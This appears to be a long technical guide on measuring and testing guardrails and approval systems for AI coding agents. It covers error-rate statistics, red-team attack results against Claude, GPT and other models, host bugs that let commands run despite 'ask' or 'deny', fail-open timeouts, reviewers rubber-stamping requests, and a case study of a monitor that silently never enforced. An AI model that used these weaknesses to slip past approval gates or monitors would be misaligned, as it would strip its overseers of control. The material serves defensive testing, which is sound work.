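If the log has no errors, a cautious developer can apply the rule of three to the number of users rather than the number of actions. Suppose 29 people tried a guardrail for a month and none had a false block. The trial can't rule out that about 10% of users would have one in a typical month, even if those 29 people supplied many thousands of actions.

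### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026 shows how much it matters whether the unit counted is a run or a scenario. It measured resistance to attack rather than ordinary reliability, but the statistical problem is the same. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios 10 times each, and that none of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

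If all 720 runs against a model were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or 0.42%. If all 10 runs of each scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4.2%. The correct bound is somewhere in between, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run but the scenario stays the same. A user who wants to know about new scenarios should use the 4.2% bound, since repeating one scenario provides little evidence about others.

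The same problem affects rates above zero. In the same evaluation, 42 of 720 attack runs (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with its automatic reviewer. Those successes could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from 5 that worked nearly every time. The interval is 4.3% to 7.8% if the runs are independent, and about 2% to 14% if only the scenarios are independent.

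The clean result is also weak evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 runs, compared with none in 2,160 with auto mode. If auto mode made no difference, both successes would still fall in the runs without it about a quarter of the time. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so measuring its effect would require a much larger or harder test.

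### From actions to sessions

Users experience a guardrail over whole sessions, and a small rate per action can mean frequent interruptions. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance that a session of 200 checked actions has at least one is

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

With the ends of the confidence interval for the 0.4%, the answer ranges from about 44% to 66%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If false blocks tend to come in groups, the average is still 0.8 per session (200 × 0.4%), but fewer sessions will have any. For example, if they always came in groups of four, only about 18% of sessions would be affected, though those sessions would be much more annoying. A developer whose log contains complete sessions should therefore count the affected sessions directly.

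The 55% chance of at least one false block in a session with 200 checked actions also assumes that all 10,000 of Anthropic's calls reached the classifier, and some may not have. If only 2,000 did, the 40 false blocks would be 2% of checked actions, and that chance would be 98%.

A developer can choose among several denominators for the same errors. Suppose a log of 12,000 proposed actions contains 24 false blocks:

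| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 24 of 12,000 | 0.2% |
| Actions the guardrail checked | 24 of 3,000 | 0.8% |
| All blocks | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Sessions with at least one | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Users with at least one | 8 of 20 | 40% |

All five results are correct, and a developer who reported only "0.2% false positives" would be giving the most flattering one. The first two rows are useful for comparing versions, and the session row shows users what to expect.

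Reporting the denominator matters even more when the error rate is zero. "0%" might mean no errors in 20 trials, or 4 errors in 1,000 after rounding. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from AI developers and found that their denominators counted different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge in its Gemini report. The paper warns against treating any of these counts as independent trials.

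### Which evidence survives a change

A log covers one version of the guardrail, one or more agent models and particular hosts. When one of these changes, some of the evidence remains valid. A reviewer's verdict that a deletion was harmless and authorized doesn't depend on what the guardrail decided, so it still holds when the guardrail changes. The developer can replay the logged actions through the new version and compare its decisions with the existing verdicts.

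| What changed | What the developer can keep | What needs new observation |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in the guardrail | Logged actions and verdicts; unchanged decisions | How agents respond to the new blocks |
| The language model inside the guardrail | Logged actions and verdicts | Every decision, with repeated runs |
| The agent's model | Verdicts on old actions, as tests | Error rates on the new agent's actions |
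| The host | Decisions, if the new host supplies identical inputs | Whether decisions take effect |

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out when replay is valid. The method follows each logged run to the point where the new guardrail would first act differently from the old one. If that never happens, the logged outcome still holds. If the new guardrail would end the run at that point, the developer can count the harm done up to then, provided the log records when the harm occurred. If the agent would receive a refusal and try something else, the log doesn't contain what would have happened next.

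The researchers tested this on 7,200 runs of an agent in an isolated environment, with no blocking. Two proposed guardrails would refuse risky commands and let the agent retry, as auto mode does. The researchers would approve a guardrail if at most 25% of runs had a policy violation and the agent still completed enough tasks.

| | Share of runs with a violation, first guardrail | Second guardrail |
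|---|---|---|
| Range possible from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| After rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| With the guardrail actually enforcing | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers could not make either decision from the log alone. They had saved the environment's state before risky commands, so they could restart only the runs that each guardrail would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as live enforcement, with half the agent calls of a live test large enough to reach them reliably. Treating every refusal as the end of the run would have put the first guardrail at 24.45%, just low enough for approval.

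Replay failed when the researchers changed the agent's model. The new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, while the old one reproduced all of them when given the same inputs and random seeds. Replay also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent has no information about the new guardrail. When the researchers announced the guardrail in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on tasks more often than the replay predicted.

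Shadow observations are especially useful for replay, which works best from a log in which nothing was blocked. A log from an enforcing guardrail is a poor basis for testing a more lenient version because it doesn't show what would have happened if the blocked actions had gone ahead.

### Apollo Research's retest

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research shows why a developer can't assume that a strengthened classifier still catches every attack the old version caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the new one would miss about 7.8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%).

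Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the improvement. With 100 withheld attacks, about 6 would have changed from missed to caught and 2 from caught to missed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, the split would be about 60 to 18, which would be very unlikely by chance.

The false-block rate also remains uncertain after the retest, because the August announcement gives no new figure. The 0.4% rate was measured on the version Anthropic tested in March, and a classifier that catches more attacks may also block more harmless actions.

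### Restarting the count or carrying it over

The strictest policy is to restart the count after every change. It is simple, and it guards against small edits with unexpectedly wide effects, such as the earlier rule against "prod". Kubernetes comes close to this policy by forbidding significant changes between beta and stable release.

Restarting the count after each fix can make rare errors impossible to measure. A team that needs 30,000 actions to estimate its guardrail's false-allowance rate, but observes 10,000 a month and releases a fix every month, will never have enough. Restarting could also mislead people if the team reports only the latest clean period. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions will, on average, allow 300 in a row after handling about 1,900 of them. A team that restarts after each error will eventually get such a run by luck, even if its fixes don't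 help.

Optimizely's *Configure Execution Guardrails* describes the opposite policy. The guardrail learns a baseline of normal behaviour from an agent's first 20 successful runs, flags unusual behaviour without blocking it for the next 30, and then begins to stop runs that look clearly unsafe. When a customer publishes a new version of the agent, the guardrail inherits the previous version's baseline, and a banner names the version it came from. Inheriting the baseline is convenient, but a baseline doesn't measure how often the guardrail is wrong. Even if the guardrail raised no false alarms in the 30 watched runs, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%, and a new version of the agent may behave quite differently.

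Optimizely handles changes to the guardrail's sensitivity better, by re-evaluating past runs at the new setting. Developers should do the same with a new rule. Suppose the old version made 40 false blocks in 10,000 reviewed harmless actions, and replaying those actions through the new version changes 15 decisions, removing 11 false blocks and adding 4. The new version makes 33 false blocks, and the developer had to examine only the 15 changed decisions. If the developer wrote the rule to fix mistakes in that log, this count will understate the false-block rate on new actions, so the new version also needs fresh observation. This can be shorter than the first observation period and concentrate on the kinds of work the rule affects.

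Observations of the old and new versions should stay in separate rows, because combining them can hide a higher error rate in the new version. If the old version made 20 false blocks in 10,000 harmless actions and the new one has made 10 in 500, the combined rate is 0.29%, but the version that users will install has blocked 2% of harmless actions.

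## Testing that approval requests arrive and take effect on the intended host

The error rates from a shadow log would be the same even if the host ignored every decision, so a developer has to test separately whether decisions take effect. Approval requests need the most testing because they can fail at more points than blocks can.

### The path of an approval request

Suppose an agent proposes to delete the remote branch `release-2`, and the guardrail should ask the person who maintains the code server. Approval delivery then takes seven steps:

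1. The hook fires, and the host hands the command to the guardrail.
2. The guardrail returns "ask" in a form the host understands.
3. The host holds the command and shows the request on a screen or sends it to a chat channel.
4. The maintainer sees the exact command and what it will affect.
5. The maintainer's answer gets back to the host.
6. The host matches the answer to this command and no other.
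7. The host runs the command once, as shown, or refuses it and tells the agent.

Published bug reports and release notes describe failures at most of these steps.

A mistake in an OpenClaw plugin that checks commands can leave the plugin loaded but doing nothing, with no error message, according to Panaversity's tutorial *Gate Your Agent's Tools*. ClawHub's *Policy Layer (CBS) + Security Layers*, the page for one such plugin, warns that the plugin's hook won't fire unless the user turns on `allowPromptInjection`. The sample configuration also turns on access to conversations, which this hook doesn't need according to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*. Requirements like these can change between versions, so the developer has to install the plugin and see whether it stops anything.

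In Claude Code, a hook can have a matcher, which is a pattern that selects the tools the hook covers. According to Anthropic's reference, the matcher `mcp__memory` doesn't cover any tools from a server called "memory", because Claude Code compares it with each tool's full name. Matchers that contain a hyphen used to match any tool whose name contained them, but since an update they have to match the whole name, according to Anthropic's release notes. A guardrail that used `mcp__brave-search` to cover all of that server's tools would have stopped checking them once the user installed the update.

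Other guardrails ran but returned their decisions incorrectly. NewReleases' *github mksglu/context-mode v1.0.20* reproduces the release note of an add-on for coding tools that had put its answers under the wrong field names. Claude Code silently ignored the add-on's denials until the developer corrected the names. A proposed code change by elijahr (2026), *fix(hooks): emit permissionDecision "ask" for T2 findings*, addresses the opposite fault. The guardrail should have asked users to approve commands such as `git push`, but it used the same exit path as for a denial, so it blocked the command and users could not approve it in that session.

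DashClaw, an approval plugin for OpenClaw, creates two identifiers for each action, one for the guardrail's decision and one for the action's record. Version 1.0.0 waited for an answer to the wrong one. The approval queue stayed empty, so nobody could have approved anything through it. The developer fixed the fault in version 1.0.1.

### Requests that the host ignored

Even when a guardrail correctly asks for approval, the host may run the command without waiting. In the forum post *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes a hook that requested approval for database commands that might change data. Cursor's log showed the answer "ask", but the command ran anyway. *Hooks*, a later report on the same forum, compared all three answers. "Allow" and "deny" worked, but an `rm` command ran immediately when the hook returned "ask".

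Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and dated it to an update between versions 2.2 and 2.3. They advised people to return "deny" for critical operations in the meantime. A user still reported the bug in version 2.6.11. According to the second report, 2.1.50 was the last version known to work, so a developer who had tested approval requests on that version would have had good evidence until a routine update invalidated it.

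Hosts also combine a guardrail's answer with permission rules that users and administrators write. Before version 2.1.27, Claude Code did not prompt some users who had allowed all shell commands but set a rule to ask before `rm`, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.27*. Users' "allow" rules had also been overriding "ask" rules set by an organization's administrators, according to AI Tools Aggregator's *Claude Code v2.1.75 Released* (2026). Anthropic's changelog lists the fix in version 2.1.74, one version earlier than AI Tools Aggregator does.

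These two faults involved permission rules, but hooks can run into the same conflict. *beforeShellExecution hook permissions (allow/ask) ignored* reports that Cursor ran commands on the user's allow-list even when the hook returned "ask". *Hook return value "ask" has no practical effect* reports that "ask" changed nothing under either of the two Cursor automation settings tested. Each report comes from a single user, but they give a developer good reason to test with realistic permission rules as well as on a fresh installation.

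A limited search found no confirmed reports that Codex or Copilot in VS Code ignores approval requests. This is weak evidence that neither has this fault, because fewer people may have tested them.

### Reaching a person who can answer

A test that only checks whether an approval request arrives would have passed in two reported cases where users could not answer requests they had received. SynapseAI's *Telegram exec approval button callbacks silently dropped when execApprovals not set* is an automated copy of a user's report about OpenClaw. Approval buttons appeared in the chat app Telegram but did nothing when the user pressed them, and the request timed out after 120 seconds. SynapseAI's *Telegram multi-account exec approval resolution fails with 'unknown or expired approval id'* copies a report from someone with several Telegram bots. All of the bots delivered requests, but only the default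 bot accepted answers.

OpenClaw has separate settings for approval requests from plugins and for its own requests before it runs a command. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* explains that turning on forwarding for one kind doesn't forward the other. A developer whose phone already receives OpenClaw's own requests therefore can't assume that it will also receive those from a guardrail plugin.

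Requests can also reach the wrong people. Korveo's *Openclaw Diagnostics* says that before version 0.4.0 of its plugin, everyone who could message the agent saw its approval requests and could approve them. That included the person whose message had caused the action. The plugin now lets its operator name administrators and hides the requests from everyone else.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw in isolation, lets the operator chat with the agent over Telegram, but requests to approve network connections appear in a separate terminal window (NVIDIA, 2026). An operator who watches only the chat will miss them. According to NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026), approving a request adds the address to the list of permitted ones until the isolated environment stops, so someone who means to approve one upload also approves every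 later upload to that address during that time.

The request must also show what the person is approving. OpenClaw cuts the title at 80 characters and the description at 512, and many shell commands are longer than that. A developer should put the action and its target first, and test with a long command whose dangerous part comes at the end.

### What a simulated host can't establish

Most developers will probably test first against a simulated host, a small program that sends invented actions to the guardrail and reads its answers. This is quick, and it can produce situations that are hard to arrange by hand, such as two answers that arrive in the same millisecond. But the simulation is based only on the developer's beliefs about the host, so a wrong field name in the guardrail will probably be in the simulation too. The release of context-mode that corrected the field names also changed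 four existing integration tests, which suggests those tests had been accepting the wrong answer.

Thirteen of Policy Layer's tests simulate the hook. Such tests can pass on a machine where a missing setting prevents the real hook from firing. No simulation could have caught Cursor's fault, because the guardrail responded correctly and Cursor didn't act on the response.

Reading a host's documentation cannot replace testing on the host. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, whose statements were checked against Anthropic's published pages, separately lists the claims that could only be settled on a running installation. Its two editions also show how quickly a host can change. Between August 23 and November 12, 2026, Claude Code went from version 2.1.241 to 2.1.322, or about one version number a day, and its documentation gained 41 pages and lost 29.

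### Ten tests for each host

The test action should be harmless and have an effect that is easy to count. A good choice is a command that adds one line with a fresh random code to a file on a disposable machine, with a temporary rule that makes the guardrail require approval for it. Afterwards, the tester opens the file and counts the lines with that code.

| Situation | How to create it | Acceptable result |
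|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve the request promptly | Exactly one line |
| Deny | Refuse the request | No line; the agent learns of the refusal |
| No answer | Leave the request until after its time limit | No line, then or later |
| Late answer | Approve after the time limit | No line; the person learns that the request expired |
| Two requests at once | Have two agents ask; deny one and approve the other | Only the approved agent's line |
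| Restart while waiting | Restart the host, then approve the old request | No line, unless the host asks again |
| Arguments changed after approval | Have another plugin alter the command | The approved line or none, never the altered one |
| No screen available | Run the task as a scheduled job with no approval channel | No line; the job pauses or ends with a clear reason |
| Action by a subagent | Have the main agent delegate the task to a second agent | The request arrives, and the answer takes effect |
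| Guardrail unreachable | Stop the guardrail or the server it depends on | Whatever the developer has declared |

The file is better evidence than the log. Cursor's log recorded "ask" for commands that ran without a prompt. DashClaw's records can be wrong in the opposite way, because an action stays marked "running" if the process crashes before the plugin reports the outcome. But a missing line isn't enough evidence by itself, because the agent may never have proposed the command. The tester should also confirm that the proposal reached the hook and that the same command works under the same settings when someone approves it.

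A script can check the file, but a person should answer at least some of the requests on the device they would use in practice. A script that sends approvals straight to the host bypasses the screen and buttons, so it would have missed both Telegram faults. Anthropic's guide to hooks suggests a similar small check for desktop notifications, in which the tester triggers a permission request, switches to another window and sees whether a notification appears.

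**Time limits.** OpenClaw blocks a plugin's action if nobody answers within two minutes. A plugin can extend this to ten minutes at most, so a user who is away for longer can't approve the action. According to an earlier version of *Plugin permission requests*, a plugin could allow the action when time ran out, but OpenClaw now ignores that setting. For the host's own command requests, *Exec approvals* describes a fallback for when no screen is reachable. The user can set it to block everything, allow only commands on a list, or allow everything. The same host can therefore block a plugin's action but allow a command when nobody is there.

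**Late and double answers.** OpenClaw's *exec approval manager* (2026), a history of changes to the code that tracks command requests, records a February 2026 fix for a fault that let requests be settled again after they had timed out. Such faults depend on timing and may appear only occasionally, so the tester should repeatedly send answers just before and just after the deadline. By the rule of three, 30 repetitions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

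OpenClaw locks a command's arguments when a plugin requests approval, so other plugins can still block the command afterwards but can't change it. An approval must also apply only to the intended machine, and OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) records an OpenClaw fault in which an approval could carry over to a different one. Even with its arguments locked, a command like `make clean` could have a different effect from the one the user approved, because a colleague or another agent could edit the project file behind it while the request waits. The developer should also test this case, and tell users if an approval covers only the command's text.

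An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. Claude Code runs the same hooks for a subagent's actions and identifies the subagent to the guardrail. Showing the approval request can be harder. Bamboo, a framework for building agents, runs some subagents as separate processes that can't show a prompt, so they pass the request to the parent agent's process. Anthropic's *Changelog* says that Claude Code 2.1.114, released in April 2026, fixed a crash in the permission window when an agent working as part of a team asked for permission.

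When Claude Code runs without an interface and auto mode reaches its denial limits, it ends the run instead of asking for approval. A developer who wants the job to continue can return "defer". The agent's turn then ends with a marker that the action is pending, and Anthropic's documentation says another program can resume it later. That program has to find a person to decide on the action, so it needs the same tests.

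The tester should repeat the main tests under the permission settings that users have. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many of these users would not see a guardrail's requests if they appeared only under the default settings.

### When the guardrail can't answer

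When a guardrail crashes or times out, the action either stops (failing closed) or goes ahead (failing open). Makers of OpenClaw plugins have made different choices. Inherence's *OpenClaw SafeMode* sends each action to the company's server and blocks it if the server doesn't respond. Interven also sends actions to a server, but lets them run if the check times out.

| Plugin | Time limit for the check | Default when the check fails |
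|---|---|---|
| DashClaw | Not stated | Block |
| Inherence | 1.5 seconds | Block |
| Korveo | 0.075 seconds | Allow |
| Interven | 15 seconds | Allow |
| Policy Layer | Not stated | Ask a person about commands it has flagged |

The effects of blocking or allowing all actions when the guardrail fails depend on how often it fails and how often agents attempt something harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful, and the guardrail's server is unreachable 0.5% of the time. Blocking during failures stops about 50 harmless actions a month. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions when it is working, it already stops about 40 a month, so outages more than double the interruptions. Allowing actions during failures lets about 0.05 harmful actions a month through unchecked, or one every 20 months.

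On those numbers, allowing looks like the better choice for most work, but the calculation leaves out any link between failures and harm. An agent that kills processes across a cluster may also kill the guardrail's server. Long, complicated commands may both take longer to check and be more likely to do damage. And one harmful action can be far worse than 50 retries, particularly if it deletes the only copy of something.

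The time limit matters as much as the default. Inherence reports that a typical check takes about 98 milliseconds. If a server that slow had Korveo's limit of 75 milliseconds, most checks would time out and most actions would run unchecked, even without an outage. Korveo's server runs on the user's own machine by default and should respond faster, but a user can point the plugin at a remote server. A developer who allows actions on failure should therefore publish the share of actions that went unchecked.

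When the language model that reviews risky commands is down, Policy Layer requires human approval for every flagged command until the model is back, according to its page. This seems like a sensible compromise when someone is available to respond, but in an overnight job it effectively blocks those commands. It also helps only if the failure hasn't taken down the approval channel too.

A developer can instead have the guardrail block an action during a failure only if the harm would be hard to undo. The agent could still read a file, for example, but would have to wait to delete a remote branch. This requires a simple rule that keeps working when the rest of the guardrail fails.

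The host can override any of these choices. Inherence says that OpenClaw blocks the action if the plugin crashes. Anthropic's reference says that if a Claude Code hook relies on a tool from a server that isn't connected, the hook gives an error and the action continues. The same guardrail could therefore fail closed on one host and open on the other. The tester should stop the server, kill the guardrail's process and delay its answer in three separate tests, because the host may treat each differently.

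### Evidence from one host about another

A guardrail's decisions can carry over to a new host that gives it the same information. *Shall We Approve?* tested its guardrail, Caper, in the researchers' own test program and again as a hook in Claude Code. Harm occurred in 8 of 102 dangerous tasks (7.8%) in the test program and 7 (6.9%) in Claude Code. With one run per task, a difference of one task could easily be chance. But Caper only allows or blocks, so the comparison provides no evidence about approval requests.

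Some hosts can't carry out a guardrail's decision. Korveo's plugin can block a user's message before the agent acts on it, but OpenClaw offers no hook to cancel a call to the language model, so the model still receives the message and the plugin discards the reply. This keeps the reply from the user but doesn't keep confidential text from the company that runs the model, even though the log may look the same in both cases.

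The limits can also differ within one host. OpenClaw can run Codex inside it, and OpenClaw's *Policy as code* notes that such programs may keep their own tools and apply their own permission checks. A guardrail can block the actions of Codex's own tools but can't rewrite them. A guardrail that edits commands to make them safer, for instance by adding an option that only previews a deletion, would therefore work on OpenClaw's tools but not on Codex's. Claude Code also behaves differently on a user's machine and in Anthropic's cloud. Cloud sessions don't read the user's local settings file, so a guardrail installed through that file won't run there.

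Auto mode raises the same problem on a larger scale. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The announcement appears at the top of the August article about Claude Code, with a note that the article's data is specific to that product. Anthropic says it used those findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it gives no error rates for the other apps.

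The Claude Code figures are probably some evidence about the other apps, since a classifier that detects an upload of secrets in one app is likely to detect it in another. But people may use the other apps for different work, and some of auto mode's design depends on the host. For example, auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project relies on version control, which keeps the project's history. An app without version control lacks that reason for the exemption, so Anthropic would need either a different rule there or evidence that such edits do little harm.

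In its outside test of attacks, Trajectory Labs connected Claude Code and Codex to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. Anthropic says the results therefore measure the underlying model more than the complete set of safeguards. A developer testing any guardrail can report similar limits by listing which parts of each host were real in the test.

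### Whether people read the requests

A host can pass all ten tests even if the person reviewing its requests approves everything without reading it. Delivering the requests gives people the chance to stop a harmful action, but showing that they use that chance requires separate evidence.

The main evidence is Anthropic's controlled study, in which each of 1,053 paid testers met one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers, whom a research vendor recruited, knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text of the request had changed. Setting each tester's answer beside auto mode's decision on the same command gives this table:

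| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals, the 800 and the 6, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If these testers had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is a small gain for interrupting a thousand people, and it suggests that a person who reviews routine requests may not make up for a guardrail's misses.

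The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the later group or whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command.

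The study has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published it to support a change to its own product. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore means little without a false-block rate, which the announcement doesn't give for these sessions. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limits to explain easily. It is good evidence that people in this setting mostly didn't read the requests, but weaker evidence of how an engineer would behave when changing a production database.

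Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in real use, up from the 93% in its earlier article. This rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful person who refuses only those will approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. They probably do, but people also reject plans because they want something different, which is seldom a reason to reject a request to run a test.

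Asking may therefore protect users far less than blocking does. Suppose a guardrail asks about 90% of harmful actions and every request arrives. If people refuse as rarely as the testers did, the requests would stop about 12% of harmful actions (0.9 × 13.6%). Blocking those actions instead would stop 90%. Asking is still the right choice when only the user knows whether an action is acceptable, but blocking is safer for actions that almost nobody wants.

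The number of needless requests also affects how well the necessary ones work. A guardrail that requests approval for 1 action in 4 reaches 50 requests after 200 actions, which could be a single session, while one that requests approval for 1 in 100 takes 5,000 actions to reach 50. Developers can measure the effect with Anthropic's method, by recruiting consenting participants, changing the text of one request at a random point and making sure that nothing dangerous can run. They should also change some requests to unusual but harmless commands, because a person who has learned to refuse anything unfamiliar isn't reading the requests either.

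## Setting release criteria in advance and switching on enforcement

Once a developer has measured a guardrail's error rates and has approval requests working, they still have to decide whether it is good enough to enforce. The people who decide have usually built the guardrail, and they can often interpret the log to support what they already want to do. Writing the criteria before anyone reads the log leaves them little room to do this.

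### How a team can talk itself into a pass

Suppose a team plans to switch on enforcement if its guardrail makes at most 3 false blocks in a week of 1,000 harmless actions. The true false-block rate is 0.5%, so an average week has 5. If the team names the week in advance, the guardrail has about a 26% chance of passing. If the team observes for four weeks and then decides which one was typical, the chance that at least one week passes is about 71%. The team can end up choosing a passing week without being dishonest, because a holiday or a network fault can be a good reason to discard a week, and people look harder for such reasons when they dislike the result.

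The bias can also run the other way, because a team that dreads complaints can always find a reason to observe for another month.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, makes the same argument about releasing a newly trained model. It calls choosing thresholds after seeing the results "a reward hack on yourself". It recommends storing the thresholds with the settings of the training run, checking them with a program and releasing the model only if it passes all of them. It also rejects one measure as a sole criterion because a low value can mean either healthy or failed training, an ambiguity that a guardrail's block rate shares.

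A release criterion has to specify which statistic it applies to. When Uber tested the model behind *Persona Guardrail* at 50 requests per second, 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 104. The model would pass or fail a criterion of "under 100 milliseconds" depending on which percentile the team picked afterwards. Uber's target is for the 90th percentile.

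A criterion also has to measure errors, not a proxy such as disagreement between versions. Uber compares a new version's shadow decisions with those of the version in force, but *Persona Guardrail* treats the disagreements as cases to investigate. If two versions disagree on 12 of 1,000 decisions, the new version could be right in all 12, and a limit on disagreement would count those improvements against it.

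*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists what to record before giving an agent more freedom, including how often people override it and whether its performance holds up across shifts and teams. It sets no thresholds because they depend on the field, so each developer has to choose its own. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that approvers make inconsistent decisions when nobody has stated what a change must do to pass.

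### Wu's observer

*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, published by the independent researcher Wei Wu in October 2026, is an unusually complete account of following this advice. Wu runs a system of agents that writes digests and summaries and sometimes turns an internal error into fluent text. In one case, a nightly job collected error messages instead of source material, and a language model wrote them up as an analysis of a "platform crisis".

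The observer checks the finished texts for such cases once a day, using five fixed rules that search for signs such as error codes or the same filler repeated three times. If a rule fires, a language model reviews the text and must quote its evidence. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the text.

The observer doesn't check or block actions. In shadow mode, it adds a separate section to a daily report. In enforcing mode, its verdicts also affect quality scores and alert a person. A false alarm therefore costs less than a false block would, but Wu faced the same kind of decision as a guardrail's developer. Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three criteria, all of which had to hold:

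1. No unfixed pattern of false alarms that recurs daily or across several sources.
2. At least one confirmed true alert, or a window without any alerts.
3. Almost no calls to the language model on days without alerts, so that the cost is sustainable.

The first run, on June 29, produced a false alarm. The rule against repeated filler fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately share, and in enforcing mode it would have fired every day. Wu narrowed the rule that day and repeated the offline tests. The shadow window then ran for 26 days, from June 30 to July 25, without an alert. Wu checked the criteria on July 24, a day before the window closed, and all three held, though the second did so only because it allowed an alternative condition. The criteria, as the paper states them, set no minimum length for the window, so a week without alerts might also have passed.

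The observer began enforcing on July 26. Wu had planned to study 14 days of enforcement but got usable data for 12, because the log did not yet record the mode on the first day and the computer was off on the last. There were no alerts in those 12 days. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so Wu reported it as undefined (0 divided by 0). The analysis rules had already barred presenting a period without alerts as a success, for example by claiming 100% precision.

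The paper is inconsistent about when Wu set those rules. Its abstract says he or she did so before the enforcing window opened, but a later section gives the date as July 31, several days after enforcement began, and says only that nobody had yet read the window's data. Nothing fired, so the difference didn't affect the result, but it could have in a busier fortnight. A public, dated copy of the criteria would let readers check the order.

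Offline tests of the five rules provide the only evidence that the observer can catch anything:

| Test cases | Result | What the count leaves possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases of fabricated text | 6 of 6 caught | Missing up to 39% of such cases |
| Clean texts | 0 of 4 flagged | Flagging up to 53% of clean texts |
| New patterns | 0 of 4 caught | Catching at most 53% of new patterns |

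The bounds assume the cases are random samples, which is too favorable for the first row because Wu designed the rules from past incidents like these. The last row is the most informative. One of the new cases was an invented conference acceptance, which contains no error code or repeated filler for a rule to match. The language model might detect it, but by default the model runs only after a rule has fired, so it would not check this text.

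Wu's study covers one system with one human operator. Anthropic's Claude helped build the observer and draft the paper, and Wu and Claude labelled the past incidents without an independent reviewer. Wu discloses these limits and reports that only 3 of the 24 labelled incidents were fully visible to the observer and 5 were partly visible. The other 16 left no text for it to read.

### Defects around the switch

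Checking the switch before using it revealed two defects. First, the program that starts the observer never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode even if Wu had changed the setting to "on". Nobody had noticed because shadow mode was the default. Second, automated tests on the production computer had been adding about three invented failures a day to the real score history, which was part of the evidence, for about two months. Wu excluded these rows and stopped the tests from writing more.

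An audit on the first day of enforcement found a third defect. The observer added its verdicts to the list of problems after the software had prepared the scoring request from that list. The scores were therefore the same as they would have been in shadow mode, although reports listed the verdicts as affecting them.

On a day without alerts, a working enforcement switch and a broken one produce the same report. Testers can tell them apart by adding a temporary rule that forbids a harmless command, then trying the command once in each mode. It should run in observing mode and be blocked in enforcing mode.

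Software can also display the setting in use. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and several language models. The gateway shows administrators both the saved version of the rules and the version it is enforcing, so they can see when a change goes live. This display would have exposed Wu's missing setting but not the scoring fault, because there the observer had the right setting and its verdicts still changed nothing.

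### Disabling a detector on purpose

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. For months, 67 checks in Wu's system passed because they ran an empty piece of code. Wu now tests each of the observer's rules by switching it off. Each of the six known cases depends on a single rule. The test software disables that rule and reruns the case, and the test passes only if the observer misses it. The observer missed all six, which shows that it had been detecting them because of those rules.

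For a guardrail with a rule against deleting source code, the test would go as follows on a disposable copy:

1. Propose the deletion with the rule on. The guardrail should block it.
2. Turn off only that rule and propose the same deletion. It should go ahead.
3. Turn the rule back on and repeat. The guardrail should block it again.

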